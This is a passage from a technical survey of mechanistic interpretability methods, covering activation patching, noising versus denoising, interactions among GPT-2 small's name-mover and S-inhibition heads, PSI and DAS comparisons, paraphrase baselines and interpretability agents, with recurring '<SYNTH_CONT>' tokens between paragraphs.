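| Full attention, rotary | 17.6 | 56.6 | 1.6 | 24.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Alternating, rotary | 19.4 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 31.9 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Alternating, no encoding in full-attention layers | 10.0 | 68.6 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Short attention spans alone did not reduce the ratio, but removing the encoding from the full-attention layers roughly halved it. This is better evidence for an effect of the encoding than the comparison of 22 models, but it comes from small models, one task and one training run per design. All three ratios are below 0.53, so the boundary between the two groups of larger models does not hold in general. The task, which asks which box an object is in, favors lexical retrieval.

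The shift probably occurs because the model has more trouble numbering the items. Linear probes on the answer tokens identified an item's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy in the fully rotary design, 91.6% in the alternating rotary design and 82.7% in the design with missing encodings. Accuracy for the item's partner stayed at about 99% in all three. The place is therefore harder to read in the last two designs, but it would take a matching intervention to show that this causes the shift.

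The design with missing encodings was much better at finding several values at once. On a test of retrieving all the values attached to a key, it scored 80.8, compared with 35.0 for the fully rotary design. It was worse at choosing between similar keys. With four keys that were each four words long and had two words in common, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 84.6% for the fully rotary design.

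Enouen and Galhotra attribute this trade-off to the shift towards lexical retrieval. But the alternating rotary design had the highest positional ratio of the three and also fell to 75.4% on the similar keys, so the shift can't account for every loss.

### One label per answer

The positional ratio leaves out unknown answers, which make up between 6.5% and 43.2% of all answers across the 22 models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these answers cluster around the positional index in the models they studied. Many of them are probably near misses caused by a blurred positional signal. If so, a model with a more blurred signal will have a lower ratio even if it relies on position just as much.

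The effect could be large enough to remove the separation. The following ratios are calculated from the published shares and do not appear in the paper. If every unknown answer counts as positional, SmolLM3 has a ratio of 1.56, above three rotary models, Gemma-2 2B (1.41), Llama-3.1 8B (1.27) and Gemma-2 9B (1.25). SmolLM3 overtakes Llama-3.1 8B once just over a quarter of each model's unknown answers count as positional. The controlled result is more robust. With all unknown answers counted as positional, the design with missing encodings still has the lowest ratio for the shorter context, at 0.43, compared with 0.72 and 1.05 for the other two designs.

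In Gemma-4 12B, 40.3% of the patches did not change the answer, even though Enouen and Galhotra patched several tokens at once. The model's ratio of 0.31 covers only about half of its answers. The separation between rotary models and hybrids holds in the average over all 29 tasks but fails on some individual tasks.

Like interchange intervention accuracy, the ratio misses effects too small to change the answer. In the invented example with ale and jam, the positional signal raised the logit of "ale" by 1, but an answer of "ale" would count as purely lexical. Conversely, if two signals are almost equally strong, a slight change in one can switch many answers and change the ratio greatly. Fitting the three-signal equation to each of the 22 models would measure the signals' strengths directly and could show whether the hybrids have a weaker positional signal, a more blurred one, or stronger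 competing signals.

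## Random names or swapped names: interactions between components

The experiments so far patched places that researchers had already chosen, such as the four S-inhibition heads or the final token. To find such places, researchers usually patch every component in turn and rank them by how much the output changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this ranking can change drastically depending on whether the counterfactual prompt swaps the two names or replaces them with random ones, and on which of the two prompts serves as the base. The ranking changes because each component's effect depends on what the other components are doing.

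### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and replaces one component's activity with its activity from a corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls, the model needed that component's normal activity. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and replaces the component's activity with its activity from the clean one. If the logit difference rises, the component's clean activity is enough to restore at least part of the answer.

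Noising and denoising can identify different components. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds both components, because noising either one breaks the completion. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's copy of "Nobel" doesn't restore the completion while "Peace" is missing.

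### Four runs of the model

A component can have its clean or its corrupted activity, and the rest of the model can process the clean or the corrupted prompt. Crossing these two choices gives four runs, which form a table like those for two prompt factors. Here is the table for name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, with three random names in the corrupted prompt. The scores of the two unpatched runs, 3.5 and 0, are assumed round numbers. The effects of patching the head are the averages that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured over 1,000 prompt pairs.

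| | Head 9.9 has clean activity | Head 9.9 has corrupted activity |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model processes the clean prompt | 3.500 | 3.206 |
| Rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt | 2.575 | 0 |

Three quantities from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, describe this table:

- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the drop caused by noising the component, 3.500 − 3.206 = 0.294.
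- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the rise caused by denoising it, 2.575 − 0 = 2.575.
- The interaction (INT) is the amount by which the component's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT, or 0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281. Some of the statistical literature uses "natural indirect effect" for the denoising quantity, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which quantity a paper measured.

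If the factors in the two-factor formula are the component's activity and the rest of the model, then INT is 4c and the component's main effect is the average of NIE and PIE.

The random-name sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so denoising head 9.9 adds a strong signal for "Mary" that was missing. In the clean sentence, other heads also support "Mary", and later heads change their outputs when 9.9 is noised, so noising it lowers the logit difference only slightly. Head 9.6, another of the three main name movers, is an even more extreme case. Denoising it raises the logit difference by 1.085, but noising it also raises the logit difference, by 0.473. Ranking the 144 heads by noising would therefore put 9.6 in place 142.

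### Distance and curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the interaction:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B is the same difference for everything else that reaches that point in the residual stream. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how curved the later computation is.

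Suppose the component contributes h and the rest of the model contributes r, and both are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. If the later layers compute (h + r)², the four scores are 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If h and r are instead 2 on the clean prompt, the scores are 16, 4, 4 and 0, and the interaction rises to 8. But if the later layers compute 3(h + r) + 1, the scores for the original values of h and r are 7, 4, 4 and 1, and the interaction is zero. It stays at zero however far apart the prompts are, because an affine function, which only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants, has no curvature.

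The formula also gives zero if changing the prompt does not affect the component, or affects only the component. To test the role of distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activity of six heads from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as we would expect when only one of the two distances changes.

They also examined 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from hand-written programs. These models store each variable in separate directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on such models, but success on them is little evidence of how well a method handles interactions in a trained model.

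Measuring the curvature of a large trained model is harder. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derived a limit on how strongly an attention head's output responds to a change in one of the tokens it reads. The limit held at all 12 places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Khemais has not extended it across several layers. Editing the weights of components in different layers of the same model revealed a measurable interaction in three of five examples of the Mary-and-John task.

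### How far the rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by noising and again by denoising, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts had swapped names and 0.509 when they had three random names. In GPT-2 medium with random names, it was 0.15. On a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996.

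A rank correlation counts every head equally, including the many that have almost no effect. Some of the disagreement may therefore be noise among unimportant heads. But the heads that do the task also change places, as these values for random names show:

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
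| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

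Noising with random names understates the importance of the heads that write names. Four backup name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but drop to between 15th and 128th under noising with random names. Three of them would still be in the top 26, the number of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

Denoising with random names misses more of the circuit than noising does. The circuit has nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. The previous-token heads pass information about a token to the next position for the induction heads to use. All nine heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising. These heads help by redirecting the name movers' attention. In a random-name sentence, the only names the name movers can attend to are ones such as Alice and Bob, so redirecting them can have little effect on the score for "Mary" against "John".

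Swapped names make the two directions agree, but all four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranks second with random names. This is probably because the swap doesn't change the information these heads carry. If Mary and John trade places throughout the sentence, the subject's name changes but the position of its first mention does not. The induction heads pass on the position and almost nothing about the name, so their output is nearly the same in both runs.

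The swapped and random prompts therefore differ in which information they change, as well as in their distance from the clean prompt. Swapping inverts the name signal and keeps the repetition, while using three random names removes the original names, the repetition and the position signal. To find the heads that carry position, a researcher needs a counterfactual that changes the position, such as the inverted-position prompts that Wang and colleagues used for the S-inhibition heads. Those prompts also keep a repeated name.

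### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022 when they removed all three name movers at once. They replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over random-name sentences, because averages over ordinary sentences would still have indicated that a name was repeated. The logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then repeated their search with the name movers still removed and found other heads that now contributed to the answer, eight of which they labeled backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers, while the others attend to both names equally or favor the subject. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

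Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head's noising effect changes once the name movers are gone. They call this change a cross-interaction. For three of the four heads that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), it is at most 0.02, so these heads contribute about as much whether or not the name movers work. The heads that respond most are less obvious candidates:

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers removed |
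|---|---|---|
| 10.2, attends to both names | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2, favors the subject | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7, negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Head 10.7 changes the most. It normally lowers the logit of the name it attends to, but when the name movers fail, it stops lowering the correct answer's logit and starts to raise it slightly. Much of the compensation therefore seems to come from this head no longer suppressing the correct answer, rather than from a spare name mover.

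Compensation also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that Pythia-1B partly makes up for the loss of many of its later attention heads, measured on a million tokens of ordinary text. Removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 70% of what a removed component contributed. At that rate, a single noising experiment would usually detect the component but greatly understate its effect.

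### Removing groups of heads

Cross-interactions also occur between groups, such as the 26 heads of the circuit and the other 118. With random names, their cross-interaction is the loss from noising both groups together minus the losses from noising the circuit (4.75) and the other heads (1.44) alone:

3.68 − (4.75 + 1.44) ≈ −2.5

Removing the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44 while the circuit works, but raises it by about 1.1 once the circuit is gone, which means that without the circuit these heads push the model towards the wrong name. This happens in most individual pairs, not just on average. In 860 of the 1,000 pairs, removing all heads did less damage than removing the circuit alone.

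Researchers often judge a circuit by removing everything outside it and checking how much of the model's performance remains. Here they would measure a drop of 1.44 and might conclude that the other heads make a modest positive contribution, but those heads do so only while the circuit is running.

For larger sets of components, the total effect is the sum of the individual noising effects plus an interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. Researchers therefore can't use individual scores to predict the effect of patching a whole circuit unless they know that the interactions are small or cancel.

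### AND and OR structures

Heimersheim and Nanda explained the difference between noising and denoising with two kinds of logic gate. In an AND structure, the answer requires both components, as in the Nobel example, while in an OR structure either one is enough, as with a head and its backup. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a third structure, the ADDER, in which the components' contributions are added together. In the table, each component contributes 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

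| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of noising one (NIE) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of denoising one (PIE) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues used this to sort the connections between components. A connection that only noising detects belongs to an AND, one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR, and one that both detect belongs to an ADDER. In GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, ANDs usually joined heads with different functions, while ORs almost always joined heads with the same function. ADDERs contributed most to the output.

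The sorting depends on the threshold for counting something as an effect. S-inhibition head 8.10 has a noising effect of 0.96 and a denoising effect of 0.25. If the same rule were applied to heads, this head would be part of an ADDER at a threshold of 0.2 and part of an AND at 0.3. Chen and colleagues kept the noising and denoising circuits the same size to limit such errors.

Gates also can't describe components that do harm. Induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7 both have positive interactions with the rest of the model, which suggests an AND. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 reduces the benefit of head 5.5 from 1.08 to about 0.58, and the harm of head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62. The first case fits an AND, because the S-inhibition head uses what the induction head supplies, but in the second, a working S-inhibition head makes head 10.7 more harmful. An AND can make a component useless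 and an OR can make it unnecessary, but neither can turn a helpful component into a harmful one, which is what happens with head 9.6 and with the 118 heads outside the circuit.

A head's interaction score measures its interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, so you can't tell from it which component the head overlaps with. The backup heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have negative scores, which suggests that something else can replace them, but their cross-interactions with the name movers are close to zero.

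Even a score for a specific pair can be misleading. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, consider an output that is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1. Any two inputs appear not to interact when their effects are averaged over the third, although the output depends on all three together. Aghilar and colleagues therefore measure a pair's interaction for every combination of the other components, and report the largest positive value as synergy and the largest negative value as redundancy.

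For ten heads of GPT-2 small, this produced some familiar results. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head had an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy, which fits an AND. The duplicate-token head and the induction head had a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy, so they appear to be substitutes. Pairs of name movers had both, averaging 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy, which would partly cancel out in a single signed score. Taking the largest of 256 values per pair also picks up noise, so small amounts of either may not be real.

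### Additive signals through interacting heads

These strong interactions are consistent with the finding that name and position have nearly additive effects in GPT-2 small, because the two experiments vary different things. For the six datasets, Wang and colleagues varied only what the same four S-inhibition heads carried, and always ran the rest of the model on the base prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues varied which components were patched and which prompt the rest of the model processed.

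An idealized formula shows how both results can hold:

Y = R × (2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok)

R is 1 when the rest of the model processes the sentence about Mary and John, and 0 when it processes a sentence with random names. In all six datasets R is 1, so position and name add perfectly. Noising the four heads with activity that carries neither signal lowers the score from 3.30 to 0. Denoising them has no effect, because R is then 0. The whole effect of 3.30 is therefore an interaction between the four heads and the rest of the model, even though the two signals inside the heads don't interact with each other.

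The real S-inhibition heads come fairly close to this. Their individual denoising effects range from −0.02 to 0.25, and their interactions from 0.38 to 1.24. They signal which name the name movers should not copy, which matters only if the right names are available to copy.

The coefficients 2.31 and 0.99 also include any compensation by later heads, because Wang and colleagues let those heads recompute after each patch. They would probably change if the name movers were removed. The four heads could also interact strongly with one another without affecting the fit, because each patch covered all four. The interactions between position, partner and pointer in long lists are different because they involve signals that a patch delivers together at one token.

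### A nuisance or a finding

Interactions are a nuisance for researchers who want a single number for what each component contributes by itself. One response is to choose prompts for which the interaction is small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Vig and colleagues assumed in 2020 that there was no interaction, after noising and denoising gave similar results on prompts that differed in one pronoun. But when prompts are similar, many components carry the same information on both. Using only denoising excludes the interaction by definition, but it also misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

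Another option is to average the noising and denoising scores, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does to rank components. This mean is the main effect in the two-factor formula. In GPT-2 small, it would be 0.30 for the backup head 10.10 and 0.27 for the duplicate-token head 3.0. Both heads would stay in the ranking, but their similar scores would hide that head 10.10 has its largest effect when the rest of the model lacks the names, while head 3.0 has no effect in that case. The mean hides a similar difference in the 2026 study's top attention layers, where noising had a much larger effect than denoising.

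Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions as results. They draw a comparison with epidemiology, where a study of stomach infections found that drinking alcohol was associated with more infections in younger people and fewer in older people. Averaging over all ages would have hidden this difference.

They also give an example from a less thoroughly studied circuit. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", it favors endings above 45. The feed-forward block in layer 2 partly compensates for those in layers 1 and 3, although earlier research had described the first few blocks mostly as a chain, in which removing one should make the next less useful. Removing the layer 1 block lowered the score by 0.37, removing the layer 2 block lowered it by 0.52, and removing both lowered it by 1.11.

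The case for reporting interactions is stronger, because measuring a component's interaction with the rest of the model takes only one more patched run than noising alone. Interpreting the interaction is harder. In the Mary-and-John circuit, heads with the same function mostly have interactions of the same sign, but researchers already knew those functions. In a network that spreads each function over many components, an interaction score could mix several relationships.

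### The cost of testing combinations

Measuring every interaction quickly becomes impossible as the number of heads grows. Aghilar and colleagues could test all 1,024 combinations of their ten heads, but the 26 circuit heads in GPT-2 small have about 67 million combinations, and all 144 of its heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Measuring only pairs is manageable, since the model has 10,296 pairs of heads.

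Chen and colleagues avoid the search by running noising and denoising side by side, which adds little computation but doesn't identify which components interact. Another option is to test a sample of combinations, as Wang and colleagues did to check whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two scores. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, produced only small gaps between the scores. When they built up a set one head at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap most, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Sets built this way usually mixed heads with different functions, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why those heads mattered together.

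## Learning from prompts without hand-designed pairs

A crossed dataset can test only the factors its author thought of, and someone has to write templates and edits for every new task. Wang and colleagues varied the subject's name and position because they already suspected that the S-inhibition heads carried one or the other. Later methods leave part of this work to an algorithm or a language model. Their successes and failures also indicate what hand-designed pairs contribute.

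### Grouping prompts by which swaps matter

Input swap graphs, a technique from 2023, start from a varied set of prompts instead of a hypothesis. The researcher patches one component's activity between every pair of prompts, in both directions, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The researcher links two prompts if the swap makes little difference, then looks for what the prompts in each linked group have in common.

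Suppose the dataset has four prompts:

1. When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
2. When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to
3. When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to
4. When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to

A head that passes on only the subject's position links prompts 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while one that passes on only the subject's name links 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. But a head that passes on the indirect object's name produces the same links as one that passes on the subject's name, because John always appears with Mary and Bob with Alice. The researcher doesn't have to choose pairs in advance, but the prompts still have to vary the two names independently to tell these heads apart.

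On about 100 sentences with five names, the groups for name mover 9.9 matched the indirect object's name. S-inhibition head 8.6 separated sentences by whether the subject came first or second, and within one order it separated them by the subject's name. This agrees with the factorial result that position outweighs name. The method also found a factor missing from the six datasets, the subject's gender. One head in another model with GPT-2 small's architecture grouped sentences by it, and so did head 9.7 in GPT-2 small. The task doesn't require gender, so it is unclear what the models use it for.

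The groups also predicted the effects of new patches. Patching GPT-2 small's heads with activity from the opposite groups for order, subject's name and gender moved the logit difference from 3.8 to −2.9.

The output can stay unchanged even when the component held different values. If a program adds two numbers and returns only whether the sum is even, the method will link sums of 4 and 6 for a component that holds the sum. Measuring all next-token probabilities makes such coincidences less likely, and the groups for head 9.9 were much less clear with the logit difference alone. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of prompts, so 100 prompts require about 10,000 runs. Someone also has to work out what each group means, and in two models with nearly three billion parameters, many components' groups matched none of eight candidate features well.

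Li and colleagues use a similar graph to repair a hypothesis. They link two prompts if patching in both directions gives the answers a causal model predicts. In one test, they trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" from three independent yes-or-no facts, each true half the time. Their first causal model had only the final answer as a variable, and DAS found directions that matched it with about 78% accuracy. A component that holds only C would score about the same. Patching C gives the predicted answer whenever C is true in the counterfactual, and otherwise whenever "A and B" has the same value in both prompts, so the expected accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 81%.

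The graph split the prompts by whether "A and B" was true, so Li and colleagues added that as a variable and repeated the procedure until they had recovered the whole formula. In lists of ten linked groups, the method also recovered the known weakness of the positional account in the middle of the list, without inspecting individual positions. The researcher must still supply a task and an initial hypothesis. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) aims to remove that requirement by learning the causal model itself from low-level measurements. Its guarantees depend on the underlying causal graph having a simple, low-rank structure.

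### Targets taken from the model's own answers

Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), Muratore and Mathis's method, still uses a hypothesis but doesn't need a list of pairs. Like DAS, it patches along a few learned directions. DAS gets its training targets from a causal model that computes the right answer for each pair of prompts, whereas PSI needs only a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for how a patch should change the choice among them.

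For example, a prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks for their color and labels its four options X, C, P and A, with brown second. To look for the position, the researcher lists the labels in that order. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each other label 0.05, dividing by the total of 0.85 gives the distribution (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06) over the four positions. In general, with p_i as the probability of the i-th answer on the list,

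q_i = p_i / Σ_j p_j

Now take a counterfactual prompt with the labels K, B, Q and D, where the model favors the fourth option. After the patch, the coconut prompt should have the counterfactual's distribution over positions, so the model should answer A. Training adjusts the directions to reduce

loss = −Σ_i q_i(counterfactual) × log q_i(base after the patch)

Muratore and Mathis pair the prompts at random, and their loss does not use the correct answer. But their list still depends on a hypothesis. Someone who had not thought of position would have no reason to list the labels by position. To look for the letter instead, Muratore and Mathis list all 26 letters. For the carry in addition, writing the list requires solving the sum.

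They tested PSI on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and also measured random directions, which the original benchmark lacked. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable | Gemma-2: PSI | Gemma-2: DAS | Gemma-2: random | Llama-3.1: PSI | Llama-3.1: DAS | Llama-3.1: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, color questions | 94 (99) | 95 (97) | 19 (28) | 98 (100) | 94 (100) | 16 (31) |
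| Position, color questions | 76 (92) | 77 (93) | 33 (33) | 80 (91) | 77 (91) | 33 (33) |
| Letter, science questions | 95 (98) | 88 (94) | 18 (27) | 97 (100) | 88 (99) | 17 (28) |
| Position, science questions | 71 (89) | 76 (88) | 33 (33) | 80 (92) | 74 (84) | 33 (33) |
| Carry | 38 (46) | 31 (35) | 26 (26) | 52 (64) | 54 (65) | 26 (26) |
| Continent | 68 (80) | 75 (85) | 61 (62) | 64 (77) | 75 (83) | 62 (62) |
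| Country | 54 (60) | 57 (67) | 50 (51) | 54 (63) | 58 (64) | 51 (51) |
| Language | 59 (64) | 62 (70) | 55 (55) | 60 (67) | 63 (70) | 56 (57) |

PSI roughly matches or beats DAS on most of the multiple-choice scores. It does worse on every city attribute, where the model's own answers are unreliable. For continent, the most probable entry on the list was correct for only 43.8% of prompts. Llama's 52% for the carry is no more convincing than the DAS score.

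On cities, the random directions score 61 to 62% for continent but only 50 to 51% for country, so much of continent's lead comes from its higher chance level. DAS beats the random directions by 13 to 14 points for continent and by 7 points each for country and language. By this measure, country is no harder than language, despite its lower raw score.

In the Mary-and-John heads, PSI's squared error was close to that of DAS for position (2.29 versus 2.20) but much higher for the name (3.26 versus 2.08). When Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS for the name, its error was 2.93, compared with 3.69 for random directions. The published evidence for separate name directions may therefore be weaker than the 2.08 figure suggests.

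### Pairing and target, varied separately

PSI was trained on more data and for more steps than the published DAS runs. When Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS with as many examples and steps as PSI, it scored 91.7% for position in layer 17 of Gemma-2, compared with 90.2% for PSI. The standard deviations across three training runs were 0.9 and 0.5 points, respectively, so the two methods are about equal.

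They then independently varied the two things a curated list supplies, the pairing and the target answer. In the shuffled condition, they kept the list's prompts and changed only which counterfactual was paired with each base.

| | Target from the causal model | Target from the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Curated pairs | 91.40 | 89.94 |
| Same prompts, shuffled | 90.06 | 89.87 |

Curated pairing adds 1.34 points with the causal model's targets and 0.07 with the model's own. The two-factor formula gives coefficients of 0.35 for pairing, 0.41 for target and 0.32 for their interaction. All three are smaller than the 0.8 points that a single one of the 122 test pairs accounts for, so the experiment provides no good evidence that either pairing or target matters much on its own.

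The choice of prompts mattered more. When Muratore and Mathis used the model's own answers and drew counterfactuals only from the 108 base prompts, accuracy fell to 84.24%. When they drew from all 383 usable prompts, it rose to 90.84%. They conclude that a larger pool of prompts makes up for the lack of hand-designed pairs.

The larger pool may have helped because it was more varied, not only because it was bigger. In Mueller and colleagues' examples, base prompts label their options A to D, and only some counterfactuals use other letters. If the 108 base prompts all share the same labels, no pair drawn from them can separate position from letter, while the larger pool probably includes prompts with new letters. Keeping the number of prompts fixed and varying only their labels would test this explanation. The prompts also come from a dataset designed to vary position and letters, so pairing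 them at random often produces an informative pair. Random pairing would not work as well on an arbitrary collection of questions.

### Designed pairs as a test

Training without curated pairs doesn't remove the need for them in evaluation. Muratore and Mathis used the benchmark's designed pairs to score both methods, and splitting the result by kind of pair reveals a difference that the average hides. These are the scores for the retrained versions:

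| What differs between the prompts | PSI | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Letters | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Position and letters | 79.3 | 85.6 |

The perfect scores in the top row can't distinguish position from letter. The second row can, and PSI is slightly ahead there, but a patch with no effect would also give the predicted answers. Only the pairs in the last row rule out both alternatives. DAS is ahead on those, but there are only 37 of them, so its 6.3-point lead amounts to two or three pairs.

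Pairs that weren't designed by hand can also be used to study a model's errors. On 589 random pairs of science questions, patching with PSI made Gemma-2 give the answer it had given to the counterfactual question 94.8% of the time. That answer was wrong in 111 of the pairs. Directions trained on Gemma-2's own answers transferred the wrong answer in 85.9% of those cases, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on correct answers. Training on the model's own answers is better suited to studying errors because a correct label describes the task rather than the state of the network. But multiple-choice science questions normally label their options A to D in order, so the result doesn't show whether the patch transferred the chosen option's position or its letter.

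Muratore and Mathis also changed the labels of the base and counterfactual prompts independently, without retraining. With digits in the counterfactual and letters in the base, the patched model chose the expected position in 92 to 96% of pairs. With letters in the counterfactual and digits in the base, it did so in only 45 to 49%, although it answered 95% of questions with digit labels correctly. The directions work when the digits are in the counterfactual but not when they are in the base, and a test set with only the original labels would not have shown this.

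Fixed pairs also make methods comparable. The benchmark assigns each test input its counterfactuals in advance, as Arad and colleagues note, so a method can't score higher by choosing easier ones.

### Changes in wording

Even a carefully designed edit changes more than the intended factor, because changing the factor's value also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles several changes. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence.

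One proposal is to compare every targeted edit with a harmless one. The main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the edit, because heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. For one medical question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens went from 5% to 60%. A simpler baseline adds an irrelevant sentence at the start, such as one about a family member coming to the appointment.

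Yang and colleagues used the paraphrase baseline to reexamine a study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for more colorful language and all in the smaller model. The method can detect strong effects, since swapping the gender changed the answer to "Is this patient male?" in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. But the null results don't show that gender has no effect, because the study had only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase can accidentally change a medically relevant detail, which makes the baseline too strict.

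Also, unlike a bias, paraphrases don't move answers consistently in one direction. On 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the gender altered Qwen3-32B's choice of profession only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. Counting changed answers missed this shift, the same problem as with interchange intervention accuracy.

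In a patching experiment, the equivalent baseline is a counterfactual prompt with new wording but every factor at its original setting. If the study patches particular tokens, the paraphrase must keep them aligned with the base prompt. The usual cell with all factors original can't be this baseline because its activity comes from the base prompt itself, so the patch changes nothing. Wang and colleagues ran one such check when they patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer openings, and the logit difference barely changed.

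It can be hard to know in advance which rewordings are harmless. Kissane and colleagues found that replacing "and" with "alongside", which looks like a harmless paraphrase, removed more than half of the signal they were studying. A baseline that included this change would have been too strict.

A paraphrase baseline also can't detect confounded factors. The one-word edit that flips both the subject's name and position would easily have a larger effect than most paraphrases, but measuring how much each factor contributes requires the other cells of the crossed design.

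### Prompts written by AI agents

Several systems from 2026 have language models propose hypotheses and write the prompts to test them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent explains what activates a feature. For each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, and then revises the explanation. A revised explanation beat the initial one for 64 to 83% of features, depending on the model behind the agent. However, the initial explanation competed with up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that revising helps.

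*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested how well ten agents could find the feature that best represents a concept among 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2 9B. If the concept is the Portuguese language, for example, a good set of texts includes English sentences about Portuguese, to separate the language from the topic. The best agent's features distinguished the concept from such controls almost as well as features chosen by experts (92.9 compared with 98.9 out of 100). When the features were used to steer the model's output towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8, though the experts had an advantage because some of their features came from public presets for steering. The agents also often misread their measurements and had trouble separating a concept from the format of the text.

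*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied the closest equivalent to the experiments with name movers and S-inhibition heads. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received 20 prompts and a list of components, proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, and could write its own prompt pairs for activation patching. Across six published circuits, its explanations often matched those of human researchers. But they were no more accurate overall than those of a model that could not run further experiments and saw only a fixed set of results, with patches from randomly chosen counterfactuals.

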